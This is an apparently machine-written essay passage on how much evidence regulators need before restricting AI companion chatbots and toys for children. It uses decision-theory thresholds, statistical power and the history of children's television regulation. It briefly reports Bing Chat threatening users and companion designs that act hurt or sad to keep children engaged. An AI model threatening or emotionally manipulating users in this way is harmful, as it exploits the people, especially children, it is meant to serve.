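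### Using regulation to gather evidence

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on how California should govern the most capable AI models. Several signatories of the 2024 statement worked on it. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count as evidence not only observed harm but also predictions, simulations, comparisons with past technologies, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They consider the science of AI too immature to insist on randomised trials, as medicine often does.

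They also want policy to produce evidence as well as use it. Companies would publish more about how they test their systems, the law would protect outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a reporting system would collect accounts of harm after release. These measures would ease what AI researchers call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on limited evidence and acting late on good evidence. The 2024 statement had already favoured transparency and monitoring, but it left many details for further study and gave regulators no clear role.

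Under the broader definition, a regulator could act on a test in which an adult posing as a four-year-old gets a talking toy bear to explain where to find matches. The regulator would still need a threshold for acting, because such a test shows what the bear can say but not how often real children hear it or what happens to them afterwards.

Casper and colleagues go further because they think the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose information selectively. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can easily spot a model insulting an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to detect. Similarly, a tester can learn in an afternoon whether a toy will discuss knives, but it would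 take years to learn whether the toy leaves a child worse at making friends.

A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before the disaster of 1986. The other biases Casper and colleagues describe are those of researchers, who come from a narrow range of countries and cultures, tend to value performance over users' rights, and often depend on industry. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Children have less influence over the research than almost any other group of users, since none of them design the studies.

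Other biases make risks look greater than they are. Thierer points out that bad news sells and that alarming research attracts attention and funding. So a regulator cannot correct for bias simply by assuming that the true risk is higher than the studies suggest.

The remedy that Casper and colleagues propose depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what a company may do with its AI, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation governs how the company goes about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. They accept that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list fifteen goals, which fall into four groups:

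| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Give governments the means to study AI | Government AI institutes; registration of models |
| Make companies write things down | Intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
| Track what happens after release | Monitoring reports; labels on AI-generated content; incident reports |
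| Let outsiders use the information | Access to documents; comparison of companies' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |

Much of the list is about paperwork because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help an opponent in court. If every company must document its risks, and courts can compare the results, a company gains less by staying ignorant. Casper and colleagues counted nine of the fifteen goals as fully adopted by the European Union in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted one. American states have since begun to require chatbot makers to produce some of this evidence.

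Some critics object that such rules are burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the hardest parts. That is less reassuring for a small toymaker that rents its model from one of them. Other critics fear that paperwork requirements will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that any later ban would happen because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

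The proposal is a good answer to anyone who opposes all regulation until more evidence arrives, but it has two gaps for children's products. First, a risk assessment written before release cannot contain the results of a five-year study, and only a few of the proposal's goals would help anyone run one. ITIF's call for public funding of research on children's social development may do more to produce such studies. Second, process rules don't settle what to do until the evidence arrives, because children keep using a chatbot while its maker writes the reports.

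### Does the tobacco comparison fit?

Casper and colleagues suspect that some calls for evidence are a delaying tactic. They argue that in past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased research to cast doubt on a risk, then said there was too little evidence to act. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess the subject. In one, from 1965, a cancer doctor tells Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer calls the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

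The quotations sound alike, but an honest person would say much the same about a hazard that really was uncertain. The doctor's position was poor because the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men. No comparable finding exists yet for companion chatbots.

ITIF similarly replies that the evidence against cigarettes is indisputable and that every brand contains the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ from one another. *On AI and Children*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers child-safety laws broadly sensible but also objects to sweeping statements such as "AI is harmful for children". The differences between chatbots are a strong argument against treating a maths tutor and a flirtatious companion alike, but a weaker one against restricting a particular design, such as a companion that acts sad when a child fails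 to log in, which ITIF itself counts as a negative use. ITIF's comparison also relies on what scientists know about cigarettes today, but people smoked for decades without that knowledge.

The comparison with tobacco is more useful as a warning about who controls the evidence. Chatbot companies hold the records of what children say to their products, and they have commercial reasons not to publish anything alarming. Even here the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and Hiscott, who argues for the comparison, concedes that some AI leaders publicise the dangers of their own technology, though possibly to persuade regulators to rely on them.

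There is some direct evidence on whether AI companies swamp regulators with favourable research. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, and those from universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. Companies could still influence regulation earlier, by deciding which studies get done, or elsewhere in government. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from American states, found that industry had disproportionate weight on the committees behind the reports, which rarely considered slowing or refusing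 AI.

A writer for the AI news site Transformer suggests testing whether a call for more evidence before regulation is sincere by asking those who make it to say in advance what evidence would change their minds and which rule would follow. The 2024 statement proposed a blueprint along these lines. For companion chatbots, for example, a legal time limit might follow if two independent studies tracked children for a year and found that heavy users lost more friends than similar children who rarely used the chatbots. ITIF names no finding that would lead it to accept such a limit, and California's legislators named none that would end the toy ban early.

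## How much evidence is enough and how long it takes to gather

A short formula from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can help a regulator decide in advance how much evidence is enough. To use it, the regulator estimates the probability that a product is harmful and judges how bad it would be to miss a harm compared with raising a false alarm.

Suppose a regulator must either ban a companion chatbot for ten-year-olds or allow it, and the chatbot either does lasting harm or does none. Call the probability of harm p. If the regulator allows a harmful chatbot, the missed harm costs H. If the regulator bans a safe one, the false alarm costs C, which is the good the chatbot would have done. A correct decision costs nothing. On average, then, allowing the chatbot costs p × H and banning it costs (1 − p) × C. The ban is the cheaper choice when

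p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

Only the ratio of H to C matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a childhood friendship.

| How bad a missed harm is | Restrict when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| As bad as a false alarm (H = C) | 50% |
| Five times as bad (H = 5C) | 17% |
| Twenty times as bad (H = 20C) | About 5% |

Doctors have long used the same reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derives thresholds for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. A doctor might give a mild antibiotic on a slight suspicion of a deadly infection, but would want to be much more certain before amputating a leg.

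A regulator who thinks a missed harm is twenty times as bad as a false alarm will look precautionary, and one who thinks they are equally bad will look evidence-first, although both use the same formula. The ratio can also differ between products. A false alarm does little harm if it keeps a talking bear from a preschooler, so the threshold for acting is low, but it does much more harm if it keeps a tutor from a child who is struggling to read.

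### What a null result is worth

Suppose the regulator puts p at 10% and considers a missed harm twenty times as bad as a false alarm. Since 10% is above the threshold of about 5%, the chatbot stays off the market. Researchers in a country that allows it then compare children who use it with similar children who don't. They get a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference. How far p should fall depends on the study's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

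If 100 of 1,000 such chatbots are harmful, a study with 80% power would miss 20 of them. With a 5% false-positive rate, it would correctly clear 855 of the 900 safe ones. Of its 875 null results, 20, or 2.3%, would belong to harmful chatbots, so after a null result the regulator should release the product. A study with 20% power and the same false-positive rate would miss 80 of the harmful chatbots, so 80 of its 935 null results would be wrong. A null result would then leave p at 8.6%, and the regulator should keep restricting the product.

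Both research teams could truthfully say that they found no evidence of harm, but that is informative only if their study would probably have detected any harm that existed.

| | Study with 80% power | Study with 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| p after a null result | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| p after a finding of harm | 64% | 31% |
| Starting values of p at which the result could change the decision | 0.3% to 19% | 1.2% to 5.6% |

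With p at 10%, no result from the weaker study could change the regulator's decision, so running it for that purpose would waste money. Several weak studies can still add up. Five null results in a row would lower p to about 4.5%, provided the studies did not share a flaw, such as relying on children's own reports of how they feel.

Dekay, Small and colleagues (2002), in *Risk-based decision analysis in support of precautionary policies*, built a general version of this model, with thresholds for when to avoid a risky activity without further study, go ahead without further study, or run the study first and follow its result. With the 80%-power study in the example, and ignoring its cost, a regulator whose initial p is above 19% should restrict straight away, because even a null result would leave p too high, and one whose initial p is below 0.3% should release straight away. Calling for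 more research is therefore justified only when p starts between these thresholds and the proposed study is strong enough to change the decision.

### The value of waiting

The formula treats the decision as final, but a regulator can often decide again later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wilderness that somebody wants to develop. The owner can preserve it this year and still develop it next year, but can never get it back once it is developed. If the owner expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, even if the owner doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. This benefit is called the option value of waiting, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

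In the running example, a permanent ban causes an average loss of 0.9C, because there is a 90% chance that the chatbot is safe. If the regulator instead banned it only until the 80%-power study was finished, and then followed the result, the average loss would be about 0.45C with immediate results. If benefits and harms build up evenly over time, a study that takes four-fifths of the period for which the company would have sold the chatbot achieves only a fifth of that reduction. Without a study there is no reduction, so the option value of California's toy ban, which requires no research, depends on what researchers elsewhere decide to do.

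People usually cite irreversibility as a reason for precaution, but delaying a product can also have irreversible effects. The argument for precaution is strong in child development, because a child who spends ages eight to twelve practising friendship on a machine that never disagrees cannot have those years again. Neither can a child who misses out on a good tutor. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible as well as the benefits it protects, as when a company buys equipment with only one use. A small toymaker that goes bankrupt during a moratorium will not reopen even if a study later finds its toys safe.

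Investors apply a similar idea when they delay a purchase they could not undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two ideas are related, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation. The environmental version measures only the value of learning while the wilderness is preserved, whereas the investors' version measures the whole net value of preserving it when learning is possible. A regulator who added both to a cost-benefit analysis would count the value of learning twice.

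Releasing a product can have option value too, as long as the regulator can withdraw it if a study finds harm. The British scholar David Collingridge doubted that regulators usually can. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that nobody knows enough about a new technology's effects to control it well, and that by the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that controlling it is slow and expensive. For example, engineers could have changed the car easily in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen what its exhaust would do to cities.

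Chatbots already provide small examples of Collingridge's dilemma. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) recounts how OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, to which some users had formed emotional bonds, and restored it within days after they protested. The companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, then reversed the decision when users described something like the loss of a partner. The dilemma isn't absolute, since OpenAI did eventually remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). But in both cases the company itself wanted the change. A regulator would probably find it harder to withdraw a product against a company's wishes, on behalf of children who might object.

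*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma has been less disabling than Collingridge expected. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road and later cut their emissions, which worked because they understood the chemistry of exhaust and the damage did not become irreversible in the meantime. Nuclear power and aviation became fairly safe because a small number of expert organisations built in several layers of protection. The article finds control harder when a technology causes harm in a new way, when the risk depends on how people respond to it, or when its uses are diffuse and poorly defined. Companion chatbots seem to have all three problems. The risk from a toxic coating on a toy is more like that from car exhaust, which may be why existing toy laws cover coatings but not conversation.

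### Why the standard of proof is a value judgement

The formula makes the evidence threshold depend on how bad each mistake would be, which no experiment can measure. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that the same is true within science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on the consequences of being wrong. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The claim about the drug requires much stronger evidence because a mistake could kill someone.

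Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Heather Douglas, quoted in *Inductive Risk*, wrote in 2009 that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

Some philosophers object that scientists only need to report a probability. They could tell the minister that there is a 10% chance of harm and leave her to decide whether that is too high. Rudner anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and must have judged the evidence for that to be strong enough. This reply seems right, but reporting the probability still lets the minister apply her own values of C and H. If she hears only "no significant effect", she has to accept whatever trade-off the researchers used.

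Researchers mostly use an inherited trade-off between false positives and missed effects. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) traces the 5% significance level to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in the 1920s called it convenient and whose printed tables gave only a few levels to save space. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who introduced the concept of power, wanted investigators to balance the two kinds of error separately for each problem, but few do. A conventional study accepts a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the chosen size but only a 5% chance of a false positive. That makes sense if a false positive is the worse mistake, but the regulator in the example believes that missing a real effect is worse.

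Kaivanto and Kwon see the precautionary principle as a rough correction for this mismatch. They show that when missing a harm is sufficiently worse than raising a false alarm, the best policy is to intervene regardless of the data, and that a precautionary rule leads to the same decision without the mathematics. The regulator with the 20%-power study was in that position. However, a regulator following such a rule, who has good reason to disregard weak studies, might also disregard a strong one.

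Value judgements may explain some of the public disagreement between experts. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, note that professional science organisations have reached different conclusions and recommendations about social media and adolescent mental health. If one organisation worries more about missed harms and another about false alarms, they could agree on how likely harm is and still give opposite advice. Unless they publish how they weighed these two errors, readers can't tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about which error is worse.

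### How many children a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, with a 5% false-positive rate, a study comparing two equal groups needs a number of children in each group equal to about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect. The effect is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely children's scores spread around the average. If a chatbot lowered scores on a test of social skills by 0.1 standard deviations, the average user would score below 54% of non-users instead of 50%.

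| What the study should detect | Children per group |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.1 standard deviations | About 1,570 |
| A difference of 0.05 standard deviations | About 6,280 |
| A rise from 10 to 12 deaths per 100,000 a year | About 4.3 million, followed for a year |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of children needed to detect it. With only 250 per group, a study of the 0.1 effect would have 20% power, like the weak study in the example. These figures also assume that every family stays until the end. If a quarter of them drop out, the researchers have to start with about 2,090 children per group to finish with 1,570.

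Effects this small would be hard to notice in one child, but they can matter across a population. If 10% of children had social difficulties serious enough to need help, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would raise the share to nearly 12%. Among a million children using the product, about 19,000 more would need help.

A regulator can make the same study less likely to miss a harm by tolerating more false positives. With 1,570 children per group, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% would cut the chance of missing the 0.1 effect from 20% to about 6%. That trade is worthwhile for someone who considers a missed harm twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

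An average can also hide serious harm to a small group of children. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) cites data from the phones of more than 6,000 young Americans. Median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, but a small subset used them for more than 40 minutes. Suppose that a chatbot does substantial harm (0.5 standard deviations) to the heaviest-using tenth of children and none to the rest. The average effect is then only 0.05 standard deviations, and a study of all children would need 6,280 per group to detect it. A study comparing heavy users with otherwise identical children would need only 63 per group. But such children are hard to find, because whatever leads a child to use a chatbot heavily, such as loneliness, may also affect the outcome. Researchers therefore have to choose between a very large randomised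 study and a small comparison that may mislead.

Detecting a rise in deaths from 10 to 12 per 100,000 children a year would take a one-year trial with two groups of 4.3 million, which together are roughly as many children as live in California. Following 860,000 per group would provide about the same information but would take five years. Yet among 4.3 million children, that rise would mean 86 additional deaths a year. A regulator would almost certainly never get statistical proof of it from a trial, and would have to rely on individual cases, tests of how the chatbot responds, and studies of more common warning signs such as suicidal thoughts.

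Small safety tests can also miss rare harms. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a rule for complications they had never seen. If an event has not happened to any of n people, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A toymaker that tests a talking bear on 300 children without a serious incident can therefore rule out only rates above 1%. If a million children then get the bear, up to 10,000 could have a serious incident without contradicting the test.

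That figure is an upper limit and usually a poor estimate of the true number. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in a decision calculation, and recommends using all the available information. A regulator should therefore also consider how similar toys have fared, rather than just multiplying 1% by H.

### Products that change faster than studies

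A chatbot trial also has to finish while its result is still relevant. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) says that a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication, while a newer family of models supersedes an older one in six to nine months. Between one and four generations of models can therefore appear in that time. A study that followed children from age eight to thirteen would take at least five years.

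AI companies retire some models entirely. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises outside developers at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, including some chat models, and sometimes only about two weeks for preview versions. A toymaker that rents one of these models may have to replace it in the middle of a one-year study, which could change what the toy says.

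*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among those from 2026 whose model had a known successor, 97% appeared after the successor did. Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem, because about four in five of the journal articles that came out after a successor were also submitted after it. Readers may not notice that a study tested an older model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that about half of abstracts evaluating language models state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested.

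The median randomised trial in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' medical collection tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper released before peer review). But 62% of the trials evaluated a family of models that its developer no longer updated. Among studies of families still in development, the trials were no further behind than other studies, although only 22 trials fell into that group. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from researchers' choice of model, so long trials are not necessarily to blame. They suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. That is good advice for a medical question that a trial can answer in months, but it helps less with slow harms to children, where the follow-up itself takes years.

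*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that a study is not obsolete just because the model it tested is old, since some conclusions concern lasting mechanisms and others concern only what the newest system can do. For example, a finding that children use an AI companion for longer when it acts hurt at every goodbye would probably apply to next year's companion if that one also acted hurt. A study of how often a particular chatbot gives dangerous answers would go out of date much sooner.

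In the running example, p for the chatbot was 2.3% after the 80%-power study. Suppose the company then wants to release a new version. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the study applies to it, and that p returns to the original 10% if it doesn't. For the new version, p is therefore about 6%, so the ban should continue. The regulator would have to be at least 68% confident that the old study applied before allowing the release.

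A finding of harm holds up much better under the same adjustment. It would have raised p to 64% for the old version, and with an even chance that it applied to the new one, p would still be about 37%. When a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, changing the product undermines old reassurance sooner than old warnings. A company that wants to rely on a favourable study therefore has a reason to keep its product stable or show that the changes don't matter.

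### Obstacles to measurement

Researchers need children who do not use chatbots to compare with those who do, and non-users are becoming scarce. Almost three-quarters of American thirteen-year-olds have tried a chatbot. Suppose a trial asks half its families to keep their children off chatbots, but 60% of those children use one anyway, compared with 90% in the other half. The groups then differ in exposure by only 30 percentage points, so a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations shows up as 0.03. The researchers would need about 17,400 children per group to detect it, instead of 1,570. Children who stay off chatbots may also be affected indirectly, through friends who use them.

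A restriction can preserve a control group. California's ban on AI toys will leave many children without them, and if the toys stay on sale in other states, researchers could compare children in California with children elsewhere. This would be a natural experiment, a study that uses a change the researchers did not make. They would have to start measuring before the ban takes effect and account for parents who buy the toys in Nevada.

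Choosing a comparison is also difficult. Goutbeek observes that a companion looks worse if it replaces time with friends and better if it replaces time spent alone, on a waiting list or on social media. Birk and colleagues report a pilot study in which a general-purpose chatbot reduced symptoms of depression about as much as one built for mental health, and both did better than assessment alone. Both chatbots may have worked, or any plausible activity on a screen might have helped. Digital mental health trials also lack an agreed way of recording adverse events, so they can miss harms that their organisers did not define in advance.

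Companies' records of conversations could partly make up for the lost control groups, because they show how long each child talks, what about, and how the chatbot replies. Goutbeek notes that companies have few obligations to share this data with regulators or parents, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only after long use. An inspector who chats for ten minutes on a new account would miss such behaviour.

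Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and Nathan Matias of Cornell University describe a vicious circle in safety research. According to the University of Cambridge, they argue in *Science* that companies leave this research to academics who lack money and data, so good causal evidence arrives late. Governments then struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to do the research. Some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial resources to safety without certain kinds of causal evidence, while also declining to fund that evidence.

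Orben and Matias propose a "minimum viable evidence" system, in which panels of experts, affected communities or members of the public set the threshold for starting to test a remedy. The threshold would fall if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. This fits the formula, because testing a remedy on some users for a few months is much less burdensome than a permanent ban. It would also reduce the advantage that a company now gets from a lack of evidence. The panels would have to distinguish obstructive companies from small ones that have no data to share because they can't afford to collect it.

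*Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* reports that a former US Surgeon General similarly wanted the burden of proof to shift towards showing that social media is safe. That shift would push companies to do the research, as Sachs argued in defence of the strong precautionary principle, but it could not make a five-year study finish sooner.

The law can block research as well. In the European Union, according to Goutbeek, studying the clinical effects of a chatbot on psychiatric patients would require classifying it as a medical device, which triggers registration and approval requirements. The same patients can use the chatbot at home without that approval. He proposes that wherever people may legally use these systems for health or well-being, researchers should be allowed to study that use. This seems right for studies that observe people who already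 use a chatbot, but less clearly right for studies that assign one to a patient who has never had it, and an ethics committee would have good reason to be stricter when the patient is a child. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by recruiting children who already use chatbots a lot and helping a randomly chosen group of them to cut down. That tests whether cutting down helps, which is close to what a regulator considering time limits needs to know.

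### What the formula cannot settle

The formula compares only a ban and full release, but regulators also have milder options. Suppose a daily time limit would cost a tenth as much as a ban and prevent half the harm. With H = 20C, the limit is better than doing nothing once p exceeds about 1%, and a ban is better than the limit only once p exceeds about 9%. The regulator in the example would then start with a ban at 10% and replace it with a time limit after the null result from the study with 80% power. A regulator who considers only a ban or full release will tend to act too late and then restrict more than necessary.

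People also disagree about C and H in ways that research cannot resolve. The children who would benefit from a chatbot may not be the ones it would harm, and weighing one group's gains against the other's losses requires a view about fairness. A parent whose child has died will not accept that one missed harm is only as bad as twenty false alarms. Someone who thought it was fifty times as bad as a false alarm would keep the ban at 2.3%, because their threshold would be just under 2%. Dekay and colleagues treat such differences as rational and suggest using the model to locate them. If two sides find that they agree on p but differ on C, they can stop arguing about p.

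The starting value of 10% was an assumption. For a new product, experts have to estimate it from similar products and plausible mechanisms, and they may differ widely. Suppose their estimates run from 1% to 30%. After one null result from a study with 80% power, the range is 0.2% to about 8%, which still straddles the 5% threshold. After a second independent null result, even the highest estimate is below 2%. Good studies can therefore bring people with very different starting estimates to the same decision, if the product stays on the market in the same form for long enough to complete them. If nobody can offer even a rough range, the formula can't be used. A regulator then needs a rule such as Gardiner's, which doesn't use probabilities, or Steel's, which depends only on whether the evidence meets a condition set in advance.

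## Children's television from the 1950s to the 1990s

Television reached most American homes years before the first full-length study of its effects on American children appeared in 1961. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) reports that the share of high-school graduates with a television set rose from 8% in 1949 to 82% in 1955. Congress held its first hearing on television's effects on children in 1952. In effect, the country took an evidence-first approach and mostly kept to it for the next forty years, so the record shows how long proof took to arrive and what happened in the meantime.

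### Twenty years of asking for research

According to the American history website History Matters, Congress did nothing after the 1952 hearing, partly because the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code on programme content that year. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency returned to the subject in 1954 and 1955. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that most witnesses at the final hearings wanted scientific research, "for perhaps several years", to find out whether television contributed to delinquency. These witnesses included broadcasters, for whom a delay was convenient, but also educators and researchers.

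The subcommittee's report, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Television and Juvenile Delinquency* (1956), summarised studies that counted the crimes and violent acts in programmes children could see. Such counts, like tests of what a toy bear will say, describe the product but do not show how it affects children.

Larger studies followed. *Television and the Child* (Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince, 1958) examined English children, and an information office funded by American stations and networks reprinted its first four chapters. Schramm and two colleagues spent three years studying ten communities in the United States and Canada for *Television in the Lives of Our Children* (1961). They concluded that some television harms some children under some conditions, that it may benefit others, and that for most it is "probably neither harmful nor particularly beneficial". This is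 hard to dispute, but they did not estimate how many children were harmed, which gave a regulator little to act on.

A 1959 comparison of two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television, showed that television displaced play and sleep. First-graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. They played for 33 fewer minutes than children in the other town and slept for 13 fewer. Such comparisons were becoming difficult in the United States, which had more television sets than homes by 1960.

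### The Surgeon General's report

In March 1969 Senator John Pastore, who chaired the Senate's communications subcommittee, asked for a study to establish scientifically whether violent programmes harmed children. He said that once it was finished, everyone could sit down and decide "what action if any is necessary" (*Pastore Hearings*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting). He did not say what action each possible finding would warrant.

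The job went to the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public-health official, who appointed a committee of twelve behavioural scientists. Because he expected to need the industry's cooperation, he first sent a list of 40 candidates to the three national networks and the National Association of Broadcasters and asked whom they considered unsuitable. The association and two of the networks named seven people, including Albert Bandura and Leonard Berkowitz, psychologists whose experiments suggested that watching violence makes people more aggressive. The Surgeon General removed all seven, then chose eleven members from the remaining 33 and one from outside the list. One member worked for CBS and another for NBC.

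Most members of the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior learned of this procedure only later. Their report, *Television and Growing Up* (1972), called it a "serious error" and said that no group should be able to veto candidates. Nobody can know how a different committee would have worded the report's conclusions, but the veto gave critics a reason to distrust any reassurance in them.

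The committee had evidence from experiments and surveys. About 20 published experiments showed that children can copy aggression they see on a screen, and about 30 more seemed to show that violent films make viewers more aggressive in general, at least briefly and in a laboratory. The surveys measured whether children who watched more violence behaved more aggressively in ordinary life. Most of the correlations lay between zero and 0.20, and a few reached 0.30. A correlation of 0.20 means that differences in viewing statistically account for about 4% of the variation in aggression. The surveys could not show whether viewing caused the aggression or something else, such as how parents punished their children, led to both.

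Putting the two together, the members found a "preliminary and tentative indication" that violent television causes aggression. They thought it probably did so only in children already inclined to aggression, and only in some circumstances. They could not estimate how many such children there were, because no experiment had used a representative sample. This was the most important gap for a regulator, because most American children watched at least two hours a day, and even a small susceptible fraction could have been a great many children.

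Jesse Steinfeld, Surgeon General when the report appeared, predicted in his foreword that people would look in it for support for what they already believed. The New York Times headlined its story "TV Violence Held Unharmful to Youth". At Senate hearings in March 1972, published as the Commerce Committee's *Surgeon General's report by the Scientific Advisory Committee* (1972), Steinfeld testified that the evidence justified immediate remedial action. About a decade later, a presenter on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *TV Violence* said that the advisory committee had agreed with an earlier national commission that television violence makes violent behaviour more likely, but left out the qualifications attached to the committee's finding. By then an update to the report had surveyed some 2,500 studies, and the two sides were still arguing.

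More research did not end the dispute, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how much evidence would justify action. Steinfeld thought a tentative causal finding was enough to act on, while others could cite the same tentativeness as a reason to wait. The committee thought Pastore had asked too narrow a question. It thought a more useful question was which changes to programmes would reduce aggression and what other effects those changes would have, but it could not answer that either.

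### The attempt to restrict advertising

The most ambitious attempt to regulate children's television targeted its commercials. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took up the issue in the late 1970s after three advocacy groups petitioned it. Westen, who ran the case, describes it in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. Children aged two to eleven watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugary products.

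Psychologists told the agency that many three- to five-year-olds believed the characters were real and lived inside the television set. Slightly older children said they could tell a commercial from a programme, but when asked how, some answered that the commercial was funnier. One expert explained that a young child saw the cartoon tiger selling Frosted Flakes as a friend who wanted the child to grow up big and strong. The staff argued that a commercial deceives a viewer who doesn't know that somebody is selling something. Under that theory, they did not have to show that the commercial damaged the child's health.

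In April 1978 the FTC invited comments on three main proposals. It received more than 60,000 pages of comments and held hearings that produced another 6,000 pages of transcripts. Its staff gave their conclusions in March 1981.

| Proposal | What the staff concluded about the evidence | Why they recommended no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand it | Children aged six and under cannot understand or evaluate its persuasive purpose | No workable way to separate these children from the rest of the audience |
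| Ban advertising to older children for the foods worst for their teeth | Little evidence that the commercials raised consumption | No accepted way to measure how much decay a particular food causes |
| Make advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health messages | Inconclusive on whether the commercials changed children's ideas about nutrition | The remedy depended on that missing link |

The proposals failed for different reasons. For the youngest children, the staff had met their evidence threshold but lacked a remedy. Beales's *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* reports that a ban covering programmes in which children aged two to six made up at least 30% of viewers would have applied to only one network programme, the well-regarded *Captain Kangaroo*. A 20% cut-off would have covered 24 programmes, most of them on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13% of their viewing. Up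 to four-fifths of the audience for those programmes would have been older viewers who did not need the protection. Warnings inside the commercials would not have helped, because children who could not understand a commercial would not have understood a warning about it.

Westen's team also considered banning commercials "aimed at" young children, but could not define the phrase. A rule based on the programmes young children liked most would have applied to *I Love Lucy* and missed the Saturday cartoons. Audience overlap is less of a problem for chatbots, which talk to one user at a time. A company can treat a six-year-old differently without changing anything for adults, but it needs some form of age assurance to know the user's age.

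The tooth-decay proposal failed on scientific grounds. Sticky foods stay on the teeth longer than liquids, so a rule based on decay might have banned commercials for raisins and allowed them for fizzy drinks. Beales adds that the share of children without cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26% to 55% over the following two decades without any restriction on advertising, thanks to fluoridated water, better dental care and other factors. This is good evidence that other remedies worked, but it does not show that the commercials were harmless, since children's teeth might have improved even more without them.

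### The reaction in Congress

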